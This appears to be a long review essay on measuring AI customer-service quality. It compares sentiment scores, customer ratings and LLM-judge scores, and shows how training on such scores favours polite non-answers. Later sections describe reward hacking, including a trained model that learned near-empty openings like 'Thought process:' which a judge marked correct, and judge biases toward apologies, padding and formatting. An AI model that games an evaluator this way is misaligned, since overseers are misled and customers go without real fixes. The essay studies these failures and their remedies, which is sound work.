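In the other 44 sessions, the model's estimate was lower than the customer's rating. In 29 of these, the problem was still unsolved when the chat ended, yet the customer gave a rating at or near the top. One customer reported a large bag missing from an order. The assistant could not fix this in the chat but took down the details, and the customer gave a 5 where the model had estimated a 2. Another customer, still waiting for a free sample, was given a case number and promised a response within two working days, and also gave a 5. The model's low estimates were a better guide than the customers' ratings to whether the problem was solved by the end of the chat. The customers were rating how the assistant had treated them, and they could not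 yet know whether anyone would follow up as promised.

A separate survey asked some of the company's customers whether their issue had been solved, on a scale from 1 to 5. The model's outcome score correlated with their answers at 0.45, with a 95 percent interval from 0.26 to 0.60. The survey is the study's closest measure of whether issues were solved, but the correlation is based on 86 cases and relies on the customers' own accounts.

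The outcome score was also hard to separate from the score for the agent's handling. GPT-4.1 had instructions to mark the outcome low when a warm agent left the matter unresolved, yet the two scores correlated at 0.84. Good agents do solve more problems, which would explain some of the correlation. A model may also keep its scores consistent with one another. Hong and Potteiger can't tell how much each contributes.

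Experiments are a better test of whether ratings and resolution move together, because they change the service while keeping customers' problems comparable. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Alibaba, where two of the six authors work. In early 2024 the company randomly gave about half of 5,940 new human agents an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution. The agents could send the draft, edit it or ignore it.

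Access to the assistant raised customers' ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale, and by an estimated 0.184 points for agents who used it in every chat. But customers were just as likely to come back about the same issue within three days, which Alibaba uses as a sign that the problem was not solved. Ni and colleagues explain that the assistant gave agents no new powers, such as the authority to grant refunds they couldn't grant before. Agents also answered faster with the assistant, so the higher ratings may not be due to better wording.

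### Customers who never answer the survey

All comparisons with customers' ratings leave out the customers who gave none. Customers rated about 15 percent of the chats in the Alibaba experiment and about 6 percent of the sessions that Hong and Potteiger studied. Such low response rates matter more if the customers who answer aren't typical. In an invented example, a company solves the problems of 600 out of 1,000 customers. If 10 percent of the customers it helped answer the survey, but only 4 percent of the others do, it gets 60 answers from the first group and 16 from the second. It would appear to have helped 79 percent of its customers, when it actually helped 60 percent.

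Hong and Potteiger used GPT-4.1 to estimate how satisfied customers were when they didn't answer the survey. The average estimate was 2.91 out of 5 for the 8,343 sessions without a survey response and 3.62 for the 537 sessions with one. Both averages are based on the model's estimates, so 3.62 is not the average of the ratings customers gave. The paper also uses 2.91 as the figure for all customers, but combining the two groups gives about 2.95.

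The direction of the gap is plausible, since Potteiger's study of the fundraising platform also found that customers who left ratings were slightly more positive than the rest, in both tone and estimated satisfaction. The size of the gap is less certain. Hong and Potteiger could check the model only against customers who had answered, so its accuracy for those who hadn't is unknown. Most of the ratings also came from the chat channel, while the full set includes phone calls, and the two groups may have had different kinds of problems.

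### From observing tone to choosing it

The strongest case for sentiment comes from an older study of chats between customers and human agents. In *Mining the Minds of Customers from Online Chat Logs* (2015), Park, Kim and colleagues, some of whom worked at Samsung, analysed 173,886 live chats about Samsung mobile products. They used VADER to score the sentiment of the customers' and agents' messages, split each chat into four parts, and trained programs to predict which customers would report dissatisfaction in a survey after the chat.

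Sentiment predicted satisfaction better than any other feature tested, including chat length and response times. Adding sentiment raised one program's F1 for finding dissatisfied customers from 0.03 to 0.39. Its accuracy rose only from 81 to 84 percent, and calling nobody dissatisfied would also have given 81 percent. The most useful single feature was the agent's sentiment in the last part of the chat, ahead of the customer's sentiment at the same stage.

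The agents' vocabulary suggests why. In the last part of the chat, "pleasure" appeared in 77.5 percent of cases where the customer was satisfied or gave an average rating, but in only 27.5 percent of cases where the customer was dissatisfied. "Survey" and "button" showed much the same difference. All three words seem to belong to a closing script, in which the agent says it was a pleasure to help and invites the customer to click a button for a survey. Park and colleagues suggest that agents found it hard to ask for a survey when they hadn't solved the problem, and that some customers disconnected before the script began. On this explanation, the warm closing predicted satisfaction because agents mostly used it after chats that had gone well. (It also means that the survey itself may have reached too few unhappy customers.)

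This kind of signal is informative only while agents use the phrase selectively. Park and colleagues' prediction test covered 24,824 chats with survey answers, 4,649 of them from dissatisfied customers. Applying the percentages for "pleasure" to those counts gives the following figures.

| Agent's closing messages | Chats | Dissatisfied customers |
|---|---|---|
| With "pleasure" | About 16,900 | 8% |
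| Without "pleasure" | About 7,900 | 43% |
| With "pleasure" in every chat, nothing else changed | 24,824 | 19% |

The first two rows describe what agents chose to write. A manager could reasonably read a chat because the word "pleasure" is missing from it. The last row shows what would happen if the company made every agent use the phrase. The average sentiment of the agents' closing messages would rise, but the same 4,649 customers would be dissatisfied, and looking for chats without the word would no longer help anyone find them. A system rewarded for warm closings also has an incentive to use the phrase every time, whether or not it has solved the problem.

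Warm wording might by itself improve customers' ratings, in which case the last row would be too pessimistic. But positive emotion may not improve customers' evaluations when it comes from a chatbot, according to Georgia Tech's account of experiments by Han, Yin and Zhang (2022).

A system that writes replies can also raise customer sentiment, though only indirectly. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied human agents at a business-software company who received suggested replies from an AI tool trained partly to favour empathetic ones. Customers' sentiment improved, but in the main analysis their survey scores barely changed, and the share of chats resolved rose by a statistically insignificant 1.3 percentage points from 82 percent. An alternative analysis found a larger and significant rise in the resolution rate, and the tool did help agents resolve about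 15 percent more problems per hour. Still, a manager who saw only the improved sentiment could easily have concluded that customers were more satisfied with the service, which the survey didn't show.

In the Alibaba experiment, customers of agents who used the AI assistant sent more short affirmative replies and wrote shorter messages overall. If a classifier scores "yes" and "ok" as mildly positive, customer sentiment scores could also rise merely because the agent does more of the talking.

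Sentiment in the customer's words is harder to manipulate than sentiment in the agent's, but it can also stop indicating whether the customer was helped once a company selects replies to raise it. Selection tends to favor whatever raises the score most easily, and getting a customer to type "ok, thanks" is usually easier than paying a refund. The earlier correlation between sentiment and ratings came from conversations where replies hadn't been selected this way, so a company would have to measure it again after each round of selection.

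Better ratings and more solved problems can also go together. At Nubank, Gupta and colleagues tested a new version of an agent that helps customers with overdue loans. Its net promoter score, the share of customers who would recommend the service minus the share who would not, rose by 40 percentage points, and the self-service rate improved slightly. Another Nubank agent improved on customers' scores, self-service and resolution. Its failures to use the facts of the customer's account fell by 15 points, more than its failures on a test of empathy, which fell by 11. Nubank had selected these versions on several criteria and then checked them with live customers, so the results don't show what selecting for warmth alone would have done.

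## Which wording raises a model judge's score

VADER adds the same amount for "thank" in every reply. A model judge has no fixed word ratings, so researchers can't calculate in advance how much an apology will add to its score. They have to test this by editing a reply's tone and comparing the scores. Warm wording doesn't reliably raise scores. Many judges give higher scores to padded or neatly formatted replies, but emotional wording often lowers scores, and the same opening sentence can raise one judge's score and lower another's.

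### From prompt to verdict

A judge works from a single text, the prompt. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, divide it into an instruction I, a question Q and a reply R. The verdict on one reply is then

y = LLM(I, Q, R)

and a choice between two replies is y = LLM(I, Q, R₁, R₂). In customer service, I would contain the company's rubric, and Q could be one message or the whole conversation so far. The language model continues this text one token at a time, and a program extracts the score or the choice from what it writes.

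*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), for example, uses a prompt that asks the judge to pick the better of two answers, "considering correctness and clarity", and to return its number with a brief reason. The prompt doesn't specify how to weigh correctness against clarity, so the balance depends on patterns the model learned in training. A rubric that asks for a "helpfulness" score from 1 to 5 leaves a similar gap, because the judge may count an offer of help as help.

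### Measuring a bias with edits

To measure a bias, researchers have a judge grade a set of replies, make a tone edit or another change of style to each one, have the judge grade the new versions under the same instructions, and count the changed verdicts. Ye and colleagues call the unchanged share the robustness rate:

RR = comparisons with the same verdict before and after the edit / all comparisons

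A judge's verdict can change even when the reply hasn't been edited, because a language model can write something different each time it runs. Ye and colleagues therefore had each judge grade the unedited answers twice to get a consistency rate for comparison. If a judge repeats 98 of 100 verdicts on unedited replies but only 70 of 100 after an edit, the edit probably explains about 28 of the 30 changes.

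The study tested six judges from 2024. For length and emotion, it used 500 pairs of answers to maths and science questions, with one answer in each pair better than the other. GPT-4o rewrote one answer in each pair to make it longer or more emotional, following instructions to keep it as correct as before. For authority, the study added an invented citation to answers in a more varied set of 150 comparisons. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same.

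| Judge | Maths and science, no edit | Longer | Emotional | Varied set, no edit | Invented citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.8 | 90.0 | 80.4 | 90.6 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 99.0 | 91.5 | 65.3 | 85.6 | 84.6 |
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 97.7 | 69.9 | 92.5 | 78.7 |
| GLM-4 | 97.0 | 88.7 | 67.9 | 88.4 | 79.6 |
| Claude-3.5 | 99.9 | 95.2 | 66.0 | 91.5 | 86.5 |
| Qwen2-72B | 99.4 | 88.4 | 65.1 | 90.4 | 77.9 |

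Emotional wording changed far more verdicts than extra length did. The effect of an invented citation varied by judge, from about 24 points for ChatGPT to 1 point for GPT-4-Turbo.

The robustness rate doesn't show whether an edit helps or hurts a reply. If an edit turns 15 losses into wins and 15 wins into losses in 100 comparisons, the rate is 70 percent, although the edited replies do no better overall. Ye and colleagues tested the direction for emotion by making the better answers emotional in one test and the worse answers emotional in another. Judges became less accurate in the first test and usually more accurate in the second, so emotional wording counted against an answer. Of the four emotions they tried, fear had the largest effect and cheerfulness the smallest. The large changes in the "Emotional" column are therefore mostly a penalty for emotion, especially negative emotion, and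 aren't evidence that a cheerful tone raises a reply's score.

The penalty may not apply to Reply A, however, because its apology for a double charge is appropriate. One of Ye and colleagues' sample edits adds a lament about the cruelty of reality to an answer comparing two decimals, and a human marker might dislike that too.

A language model used to edit replies may also change more than the researcher wants. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) reports that rewriting by a model made people's workplace emails both more formal and more empathetic. If a judge prefers the rewritten version of a reply, either quality could be the cause.

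### Edits to answers that already score well

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, tested newer judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with telecom support as one intended use. They used general questions rather than customers' complaints, choosing 50 with highly rated answers and making 11 altered versions of each answer. The alterations included changing the tone, adding length, and adding irrelevant or invented references. The judges scored every version from 1 to 10.

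Nearly all the alterations lowered the average score. With GPT-4o as the judge, extra length reduced it from 9.12 to 8.78. Adding references reduced it to 3.94, slightly below the 4.00 for answers with a deliberate factual error. Gao and colleagues conclude that good judges, given a good rubric, give lower scores to answers with superficial additions.

Two problems weaken that conclusion. An answer that starts at 9.12 can gain at most 0.88 points but can lose more than 8, so the test could hardly have found a large bonus for any style. A polite non-answer that deserves a 3 has much more room to gain. The average of 3.94 from GPT-4o for references is also hard to reconcile with the method Gao and colleagues describe, which kept an altered answer only if a judge built on GPT-4o had already given it 9 or more.

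### Length and formatting

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, avoids the ceiling by asking judges to choose between two answers that deserve a tie. In 50 of these pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other, and the extra text was mostly filler. In other pairs the content was identical, but one version was plain prose and the other used markdown, a simple notation for headings, bold type and lists. The bias score is

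b = share of verdicts for the padded (or formatted) answer − share for the other

with ties counting for neither. If a judge picks the padded answer in 30 pairs and the short one in 10, and calls 10 ties, b is 0.6 − 0.2, or +0.4.

| Judge | Padded against short | Markdown against plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
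| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Llama and the two Gemini models favoured the padded answers. Claude slightly favoured the shorter ones, but −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, so its preference is much less certain than theirs.

All five judges could identify a more complete answer. In another 25 pairs, Soumik cut a thorough answer to about 40 percent of its length, and the judges chose the full version 88 to 100 percent of the time. Some rewarded filler as well as useful content.

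Formatting had a larger effect than padding on every judge except Llama. Two people reviewed 30 of the formatting pairs and chose the markdown version 57 percent of the time on average. Every judge except GPT-4o chose it in 73 to 97 percent of the same pairs. The gap suggests that the judges weren't simply rewarding text that is easier to read, though two people are too few to settle what readers prefer.

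The results for length seem to conflict with Ye and colleagues' table, in which longer answers changed few verdicts. This is probably because Ye's pairs had a better and a worse answer, while Soumik's were meant to be ties, and filler has more influence when nothing else separates the two answers.

### Apologies and closing offers

Researchers have tested the courtesies in Reply A less than length or formatting, and few if any published studies add them to service replies one at a time. The closest test is an AI safety study, *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025), which asked 11 judges which of two answers to a risky request was safer. In its first test, the answers were identical except for an extra sentence in one, so the correct verdict was a tie. The net win rate is the percentage of verdicts for the answer with the extra sentence minus the percentage for the original.

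One addition was the closing question "Is there anything else I can help you with?", which is almost the last sentence of Reply A. Its net win rate ranged from −17 to +10 points, and for eight of the 11 judges it was within 5 points of zero. An opening apology had far larger effects, with net win rates of +97 for GPT-4 Turbo, +83 for GPT-4o and +46 for Claude 3 Sonnet, but −2 for Command R Plus and −49 for Command R.

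The apology in that experiment, however, also claimed to refuse the request: "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this." The risky answer then followed in full. Safe responses to such requests often begin this way, so the sentence is a sign of safety even when the rest of the text contradicts it. "I'm so sorry about this" doesn't claim to refuse anything, and a judge of customer service is assessing something other than safety. The experiment still shows that a judge can give great weight to an opening that usually goes with a good answer, even when the good answer is missing. An apology might have a similar effect in customer service if a judge associates it with competent agents, but this is conjecture.

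The second test compared answers from different models, with either the apology or the closing question added to all of one model's answers. The apology changed that model's win rate by −8 to +15 points, and the closing question changed it by −1 to +2. These effects are much smaller because most of the answers already differed.

A rubric based on which reply solves the problem clearly favors Reply B over Reply A. The courtesies matter more when a company compares two versions of an agent that both fail to pay the refund. The replies then differ only in style, so an apology could determine which version the company keeps.

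### An automated search for other biases

All these tests begin with a bias that someone already suspected, but *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for new ones.

1. A large language model, the teacher, rewrites wrong answers to exploit a known bias, such as a preference for length.
2. The judge chooses between each rewritten answer and a correct one, and explains its choice.
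3. Where the judge picked the wrong answer, the program asks it to explain its reasoning further. The teacher then looks for preferences in the explanation and gives each one a name.
4. The teacher rewrites wrong answers in a separate test set to suit each new preference. The program keeps the preference if the judge now makes more errors than before.

An error in this test is close to a false positive. Across seven fairly small judges, the rewriting raised the average error rate by 6.9 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B's error rate rose the most, from 41.7 to 52.5 percent.

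Several of the named preferences fit polite non-answers well, including those for engaging text, elaboration, and specific steps a reader can take. But a language model wrote these names, and the main results average over all the preferences the program found for a judge. Lai and colleagues report results for each preference separately for only one judge, Qwen3-8B. The program also keeps a preference after a rise of any size, so some preferences may be due to chance.

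Lai and colleagues argue that length is not the main cause of the errors, but their own check leaves this uncertain. On another test set, the rewriting raised the error rates of two judges by about 21 points on average, but by only 2.2 points after they cut the rewritten answers back to roughly the original length. Cutting also removed whatever the extra text contained, so the check can't separate the effect of length from that of content.

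A harder test used only rewritten answers that had misled a different model regardless of which of the two answers came first. GPT-4o chose wrongly in 74.7 percent of cases and Doubao-Seed-1.6 in 20.4 percent. The gap between the two judges is more informative than either rate. The test includes only 1,178 of the 6,200 rewritten cases, chosen because they were misleading, so the rates don't show how often ordinary wording misleads a judge.

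### The reasons judges give

Marioriyad and colleagues tested whether a model judge's reasons reveal an undue influence on its choice. They attached a label to each answer, such as a claim that it was written in 2025 or in 1950. In 100 pairs of answers to everyday factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 times when that answer was labelled as new and the second as old, and 42 times when they swapped the labels. The same swap lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's count from 58 to 42.

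The reasons both judges gave were about clarity, fluency or completeness, and never mentioned a label. The study covers two judges and looks at labels rather than wording, so it is only indirect evidence about apologies. But if a judge's stated reason is that Reply A is "clear and helpful", a manager can't conclude that the apology didn't affect the score.

A judge's output sometimes shows such influences. In case studies by Ye and colleagues, a judge explicitly favoured answers for having citations, even though the citations were fake. Prompting the judge separately to look for bias may be more useful. With such a prompt, GPT-4-Turbo identified emotional wording in 96 percent of cases and Claude-3.5 in 72 percent.

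### Adding to a non-answer one sentence at a time

Suppose an agent's whole reply to the customer who was charged twice is "We have received your message." The company then adds an apology, a restatement of her complaint, a numbered list of generic steps and a closing offer. None of these additions gets her £40 back. The table gives the evidence on whether each would raise a judge's score for overall quality.

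| Addition | Closest measurement | Support for a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry about this." | In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's safety test, −49 to +97 points for an apology that refuses | Conjecture for service replies; large effects in safety, in both directions |
| "I understand that we charged you twice for one £40 order." | No direct test; in Soumik's test of padding, −0.12 to +0.44 | Conjecture, apart from the added length |
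| "1. Check your statement. 2. Allow a few days. 3. Contact your bank." | In Soumik's test of markdown, +0.10 to +0.76 | Measured for formatting; conjecture for the steps |
| "If there is anything else I can help with, please just ask." | In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's safety test, −17 to +10 points | Measured, with little effect on most judges |

The numbered list has the best evidence for raising the score, because it adds both length and formatting, and Lai and colleagues' program also identified a preference for practical steps. But Soumik formatted existing content, while these steps are new and might mislead the customer, who doesn't need to involve her bank if the shop can refund her. A careful judge could mark the reply down for including them.

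Repeating the order, the amount and the fault back to the customer makes the reply look specific to her case, though it tells her nothing new. This could raise the score from a judge that treats specific detail as a sign of a good answer, an effect that no padding test measures.

Most of these measurements come from tests in which a judge chose between two answers, while a company that monitors live conversations usually scores one reply at a time. The measured effects also can't simply be added together. Four sentences that each have a small effect might do more in combination, or the judge might treat them as padding.

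If the rubric includes a mark for empathy, the apology and the echo would probably raise it, and they should. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) compares automatic evaluators with people on pairs of replies that match in length and practical content but differ in emotional tone. The evaluators agreed only moderately with people about which reply was more empathetic, although general-purpose judges did well when the difference was large. Such judges can probably tell a full apology from "We have received your message", but they are less reliable at choosing between two apologies.

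### Differences between judges

The most detailed account of why judges disagree comes from Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, who gave 21 judges 50,013 pairs of responses. Each judge chose an overall winner and also compared the responses on 87 separate qualities, such as clarity, correctness and empathy. Cao and colleagues then estimated how much each quality contributed to a judge's overall choices, using the model

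P(the judge chooses the first response) ≈ σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here each d records which response has more of a quality, each w is the weight of that quality for the judge, and b is a constant.

Two judges can rate a pair of replies identically and still tend to choose different winners, because they weight the qualities differently. In an invented example with only two qualities, Reply A comes first and Reply B second. Both judges rate A as more empathetic (d = +1) and B as more correct (d = −1), and b is 0. One judge has a weight of 0.8 for empathy and 0.5 for correctness, so the sum is 0.3 and it chooses Reply A with a probability of 0.57. The other has weights of 0.2 and 1.2, so the sum is −1.0 and the probability is 0.27.

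Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern in real judges. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9 percent of the comparisons of single qualities. Judges weighted the qualities differently, but each judge's weights were stable across different halves of the data. Gemma-3-27B gave empathy more weight than correctness. A company that used it with a loosely worded rubric would have more reason to worry about Reply A than a company whose judge puts correctness first.

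Agreement was much lower on some of the qualities that matter most for customer service. When judges disagreed overall, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2 percent of the time. So a company can't fix everything by changing the weights, because judges also differ over whether a reply is accurate.

A larger model is not always a safer choice. Lai and colleagues' program found fewer exploitable preferences in larger Qwen2.5 models, with 48 in the smallest and 19 in the largest they tested. In the safety tests, though, the apology swayed the large Llama 3 model by 66 points and the small one by 48. Judges also differ in which styles can be used to inflate their scores. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) shows that deliberate restyling can raise scores without changing an answer's meaning.

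### Differences between rubrics and years

More detailed instructions make some judges stricter, but not necessarily fairer. Gao and colleagues tested a minimal prompt, in which they asked only for a score from 1 to 10, and a detailed one, in which they set out criteria and asked for reasoning first. They used both to score a model trained on stylistically altered answers and another trained on clean ones. With GPT-4o as the judge, the detailed prompt lowered both models' scores on all three test sets. The gap between the models narrowed on one set, from 0.41 to 0.24 points, and widened on the other two. The scores from JudgeLM, a model trained specifically to judge, changed much less.

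Soumik's results suggest that asking for reasoning may help more than listing criteria. One of his test sets, LLMBar, resembles the choice between Replies A and B, because one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. Without a remedy, the five judges chose correctly 66.5 to 83.5 percent of the time. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 74.0 to 87.0 percent. A five-part rubric made no difference to Claude's accuracy and lowered Llama's from 66.5 to 58.5 percent. Reasoning also reduced Claude's bias towards markdown from 0.68 to 0.49, but no remedy consistently reduced the bias towards padding.

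The tone of the scoring request might also affect a judge's score. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026) describes a test with five versions of a request, from rude to deferential, to see whether tone changes how severely a judge marks. A company that rewrites its judge's prompt should check for the effects of both the prompt's tone and the reply's tone.

Comparisons across years are difficult because the tests change along with the models. GPT-4o, a judge in many of these studies, looks robust or easy to mislead depending on the test. Emotional rewriting changed about 30 percent of its verdicts and the safety apology swayed it by 83 points, but the model was nearly neutral on padding and had the weakest preference for markdown.

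Some biases reported in earlier studies seem to be weakening. Those studies often found that judges favoured an answer because it came first or second, but when Soumik showed judges two identical answers, the bias was at most 0.04. Preferences for length and formatting were still strong in several of the same models. Most of the judges in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, and the tests on apologies and emotional wording used some of the oldest. A company that uses a 2026 model would need to repeat the edits on its own replies, and do so again whenever it changes the model or the rubric.

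## How training on a score produces polite non-answers

In the experiments with tone edits, a researcher chose which sentence to add to a reply. When a company uses the score as a training reward, nobody has to make that choice. If polite non-answers score well, training will make the system write more of them, even if nobody wanted that. This is true whether the score comes from a sentiment classifier, a model judge or a simulated customer.

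### The arithmetic of a penalised reward

A system trained only to raise its score could end up sending one high-scoring phrase to every customer. Engineers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model writes reply y, π(y) the probability after training, and s(y) the score. Training looks for the π that maximises

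Σ π(y) s(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

The first sum is the expected score. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if the model hasn't changed and grows as its replies become less typical of the starting model. The number β sets how much a given amount of change lowers the total.

To find the best π, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from one reply to another. At the maximum, no such move can raise the total, so a little extra probability must be worth the same on every reply. Its worth on reply y is s(y) − β log [π(y) / π₀(y)] − β. Setting this equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives

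π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(s(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp(s(y) / β) over all replies, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Whether a reply solves the customer's problem appears nowhere in the formula. It affects the result only if it affects the score.

In an invented example, a shop's system answers customers who paid twice for one order. It sends a plain fix (like Reply B), a warm fix that pays the refund and adds some courtesies, or a polite non-answer (like Reply A). A sentiment classifier scores the replies, and β is 0.1.

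| Reply | Share before | Score | exp(score / 0.1) | Share before × exp | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fix | 60% | 0.55 | 245 | 147 | 3% |
| Warm fix | 10% | 0.90 | 8,103 | 810 | 16% |
| Polite non-answer | 30% | 0.95 | 13,360 | 4,008 | 81% |

The mean score rises from 0.71 to 0.93, while the share of customers who get their money back falls from 70 to 19 percent. The penalty is only about 0.08, so the new system is still clearly better by the measure used in training.

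Plain fixes nearly disappear because they score 0.40 below polite non-answers. Warm fixes score almost as well as the non-answers, but they stay uncommon mostly because they were rare to begin with. If warm fixes and non-answers both scored 0.95, training would keep the starting ratio of one warm fix to three non-answers, and only 27 percent of customers would get a refund. If the system had started with 30 percent warm fixes and 10 percent non-answers, the share of fixes would fall much less, from 90 to 66 percent.

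A larger β protects more of the fixes, but only by making the score matter less.

| β | Mean score after training | Share of fixes after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 62% |
| 0.3 | 0.83 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 19% |
| 0.05 | 0.94 | 11% |

Between the last two rows the mean score rises by about 0.01, and the share of fixes falls by 8 percentage points. The penalty is good at stopping a model from drifting into gibberish, because the starting model almost never writes it. It does much less to prevent polite non-answers, because the starting model already writes them often. Real training usually stops before it reaches the exact solution, so the formula shows the direction of the change better than its size.

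### Sentiment rewards in older models

Researchers have used sentiment classifiers as rewards for years, mostly as a convenient way to test training methods. In *Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?*, Anand and Getzen (2024) trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews, using a classifier based on a small version of BERT as the reward. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes outputs more likely when they score better than expected and limits the size of each update. The mean sentiment score on new prompts rose from 0.27 to 0.80.

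PPO hardly changed the network. Almost all of the modified weights kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with their old values, where 1 means that two sets of numbers point in the same direction. Weights linked to words such as "useless" and "worthless" were still there. When Anand and Getzen multiplied the signals that activate the most negative weights by ten, the mean sentiment fell back to 0.43. PPO had taught the model to avoid negative wording but hadn't removed its ability to produce it. A small change to a network's weights therefore doesn't show that its replies have changed little.

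Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, tested a larger GPT-2 on openings of general web text that other researchers had already sorted by whether they tended to lead to positive or negative continuations. The team tested both ordinary PPO and a version in which GPT-3.5 marked the positive and negative phrases in each output, and each marked phrase earned its own small reward or penalty.

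| Model | Positive continuations of negative openings | Positive continuations of neutral openings | Perplexity | Variety of word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, before training | 0% | 50% | 11.3 | 0.85 |
| PPO | 43% | 94% | 15.2 | 0.80 |
| PPO with phrase rewards | 59% | 96% | 13.8 | 0.80 |

Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, so lower usually means more fluent. The figures for ordinary PPO come from earlier work. The phrase rewards helped because a single score for a whole text doesn't show which words contributed to it. A company that rewarded its system for specific warm-sounding phrases would probably speed up the shift in tone in the same way.

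The classifier that counted the positive continuations was not the one used as the reward, so the training hadn't merely exploited one classifier's quirks. The text became more positive, with a modest loss of fluency and variety. But GPT-2 is a very weak model by current standards, and continuing a review involves no customer and no problem to solve. The experiments show that a sentiment reward can easily change tone, but not how many customers would miss out on refunds as a result.

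### Near-empty answers that a judge rewarded

Unlike a sentiment classifier, a model judge can check whether an answer is correct, but this check can fail when it is used as a training reward. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a failure in a run that trained a model to answer reasoning questions. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, and had to output YES, for a reward of 1, or NO, for 0.

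During training, the model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. It stopped solving the problems and wrote only openings such as "Thought process:", "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge consistently marked these as correct, so the model earned the reward even though no answer followed. Like the apology in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's safety test, these openings usually come before a good answer.

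Zhao and colleagues tested how common the fault was by giving ten near-empty answers to a range of judges on five sets of questions, three in mathematics and two more general. The answers included a blank space, a colon, the openings above and the word "Solution" in other languages. The table shows the false positive rates.

| Judge | Average over all answers and question sets | Highest single rate | "Thought process:", lowest to highest by question set |
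|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 73.0–91.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 67.0–90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 1.5–28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 3.9–24.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 0.5–34.4% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 17.3–87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 1.4–34.0% |

Averages can hide a serious weakness, and a model in training needs only one to score well without answering the question. General-Verifier, a model built for checking answers, has one of the lowest averages in the table but accepted "Thought process:" as the answer to 87 percent of a set of competition problems. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space on 57.7 percent of the problems in another set, its highest rate.

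Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the problem. On 500 normal answers, Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts agreed with people's at a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Those answers were attempts to solve the problems. Once training rewards something else, the judge has to grade answers unlike those in the test.

Some common remedies were unreliable. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and taking a majority vote of five verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average rate from 66.8 to 50.9 percent, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6 to 40.4 percent. Hiding the question, so that the judge saw only the two answers, cut Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 87.6 percent to zero on primary-school arithmetic, but only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent on one of the general sets. Hiding the question would make little sense in customer service, because a judge can't assess a reply without knowing what the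 customer asked for.

Retraining the judge worked much better. Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 graded answers that other researchers had already used to train a judge. They took 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a full solution to each, kept only the first sentence, and labelled it NO. These sentences were typically introductions that described what the solution would do without doing it. A judge based on Qwen2.5-7B and trained on the combined data accepted the ten near-empty answers only 0.1 percent of the time on average, and 2.9 percent at worst. Its agreement with people on normal answers was 0.90, so it hadn't simply become stricter about everything.

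The fragments account for only part of the improvement over the original Qwen2.5-7B. Training the same base model on the 160,000 answers alone had already cut the average from 12.6 to 1.1 percent. Adding the fragments cut it to 0.1 percent and lowered the worst case from 11.5 to 2.9 percent. The test covers only ten fixed answers, whereas a model in training can try any wording it can produce.

A similar approach might work for service replies. A company could take replies that led to a refund, delete everything after the apology, label what remains "not resolved" and retrain its judge on the results. This would train the judge to recognize replies like Reply A, but it wouldn't help with false claims like the one in Reply C.

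### Which weakness a model finds first

A judge may have many weaknesses, and a model in training won't necessarily exploit the worst one. The judge has to accept a faulty pattern, but the model also has to write it, since training can't reward something that never occurs. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two in a single number:

exposure = (how often the model writes the pattern) × (how often the judge accepts it)

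Exposure multiplied by the number of answers in a training step gives the expected number of rewards for the pattern in that step. Each step in the experiments had 256 answers. If 2 percent of them contain a pattern that the judge accepts 60 percent of the time, the pattern receives about 3.1 rewards. A pattern that the judge accepts 90 percent of the time but that appears in only 0.5 percent of answers receives about 1.2.

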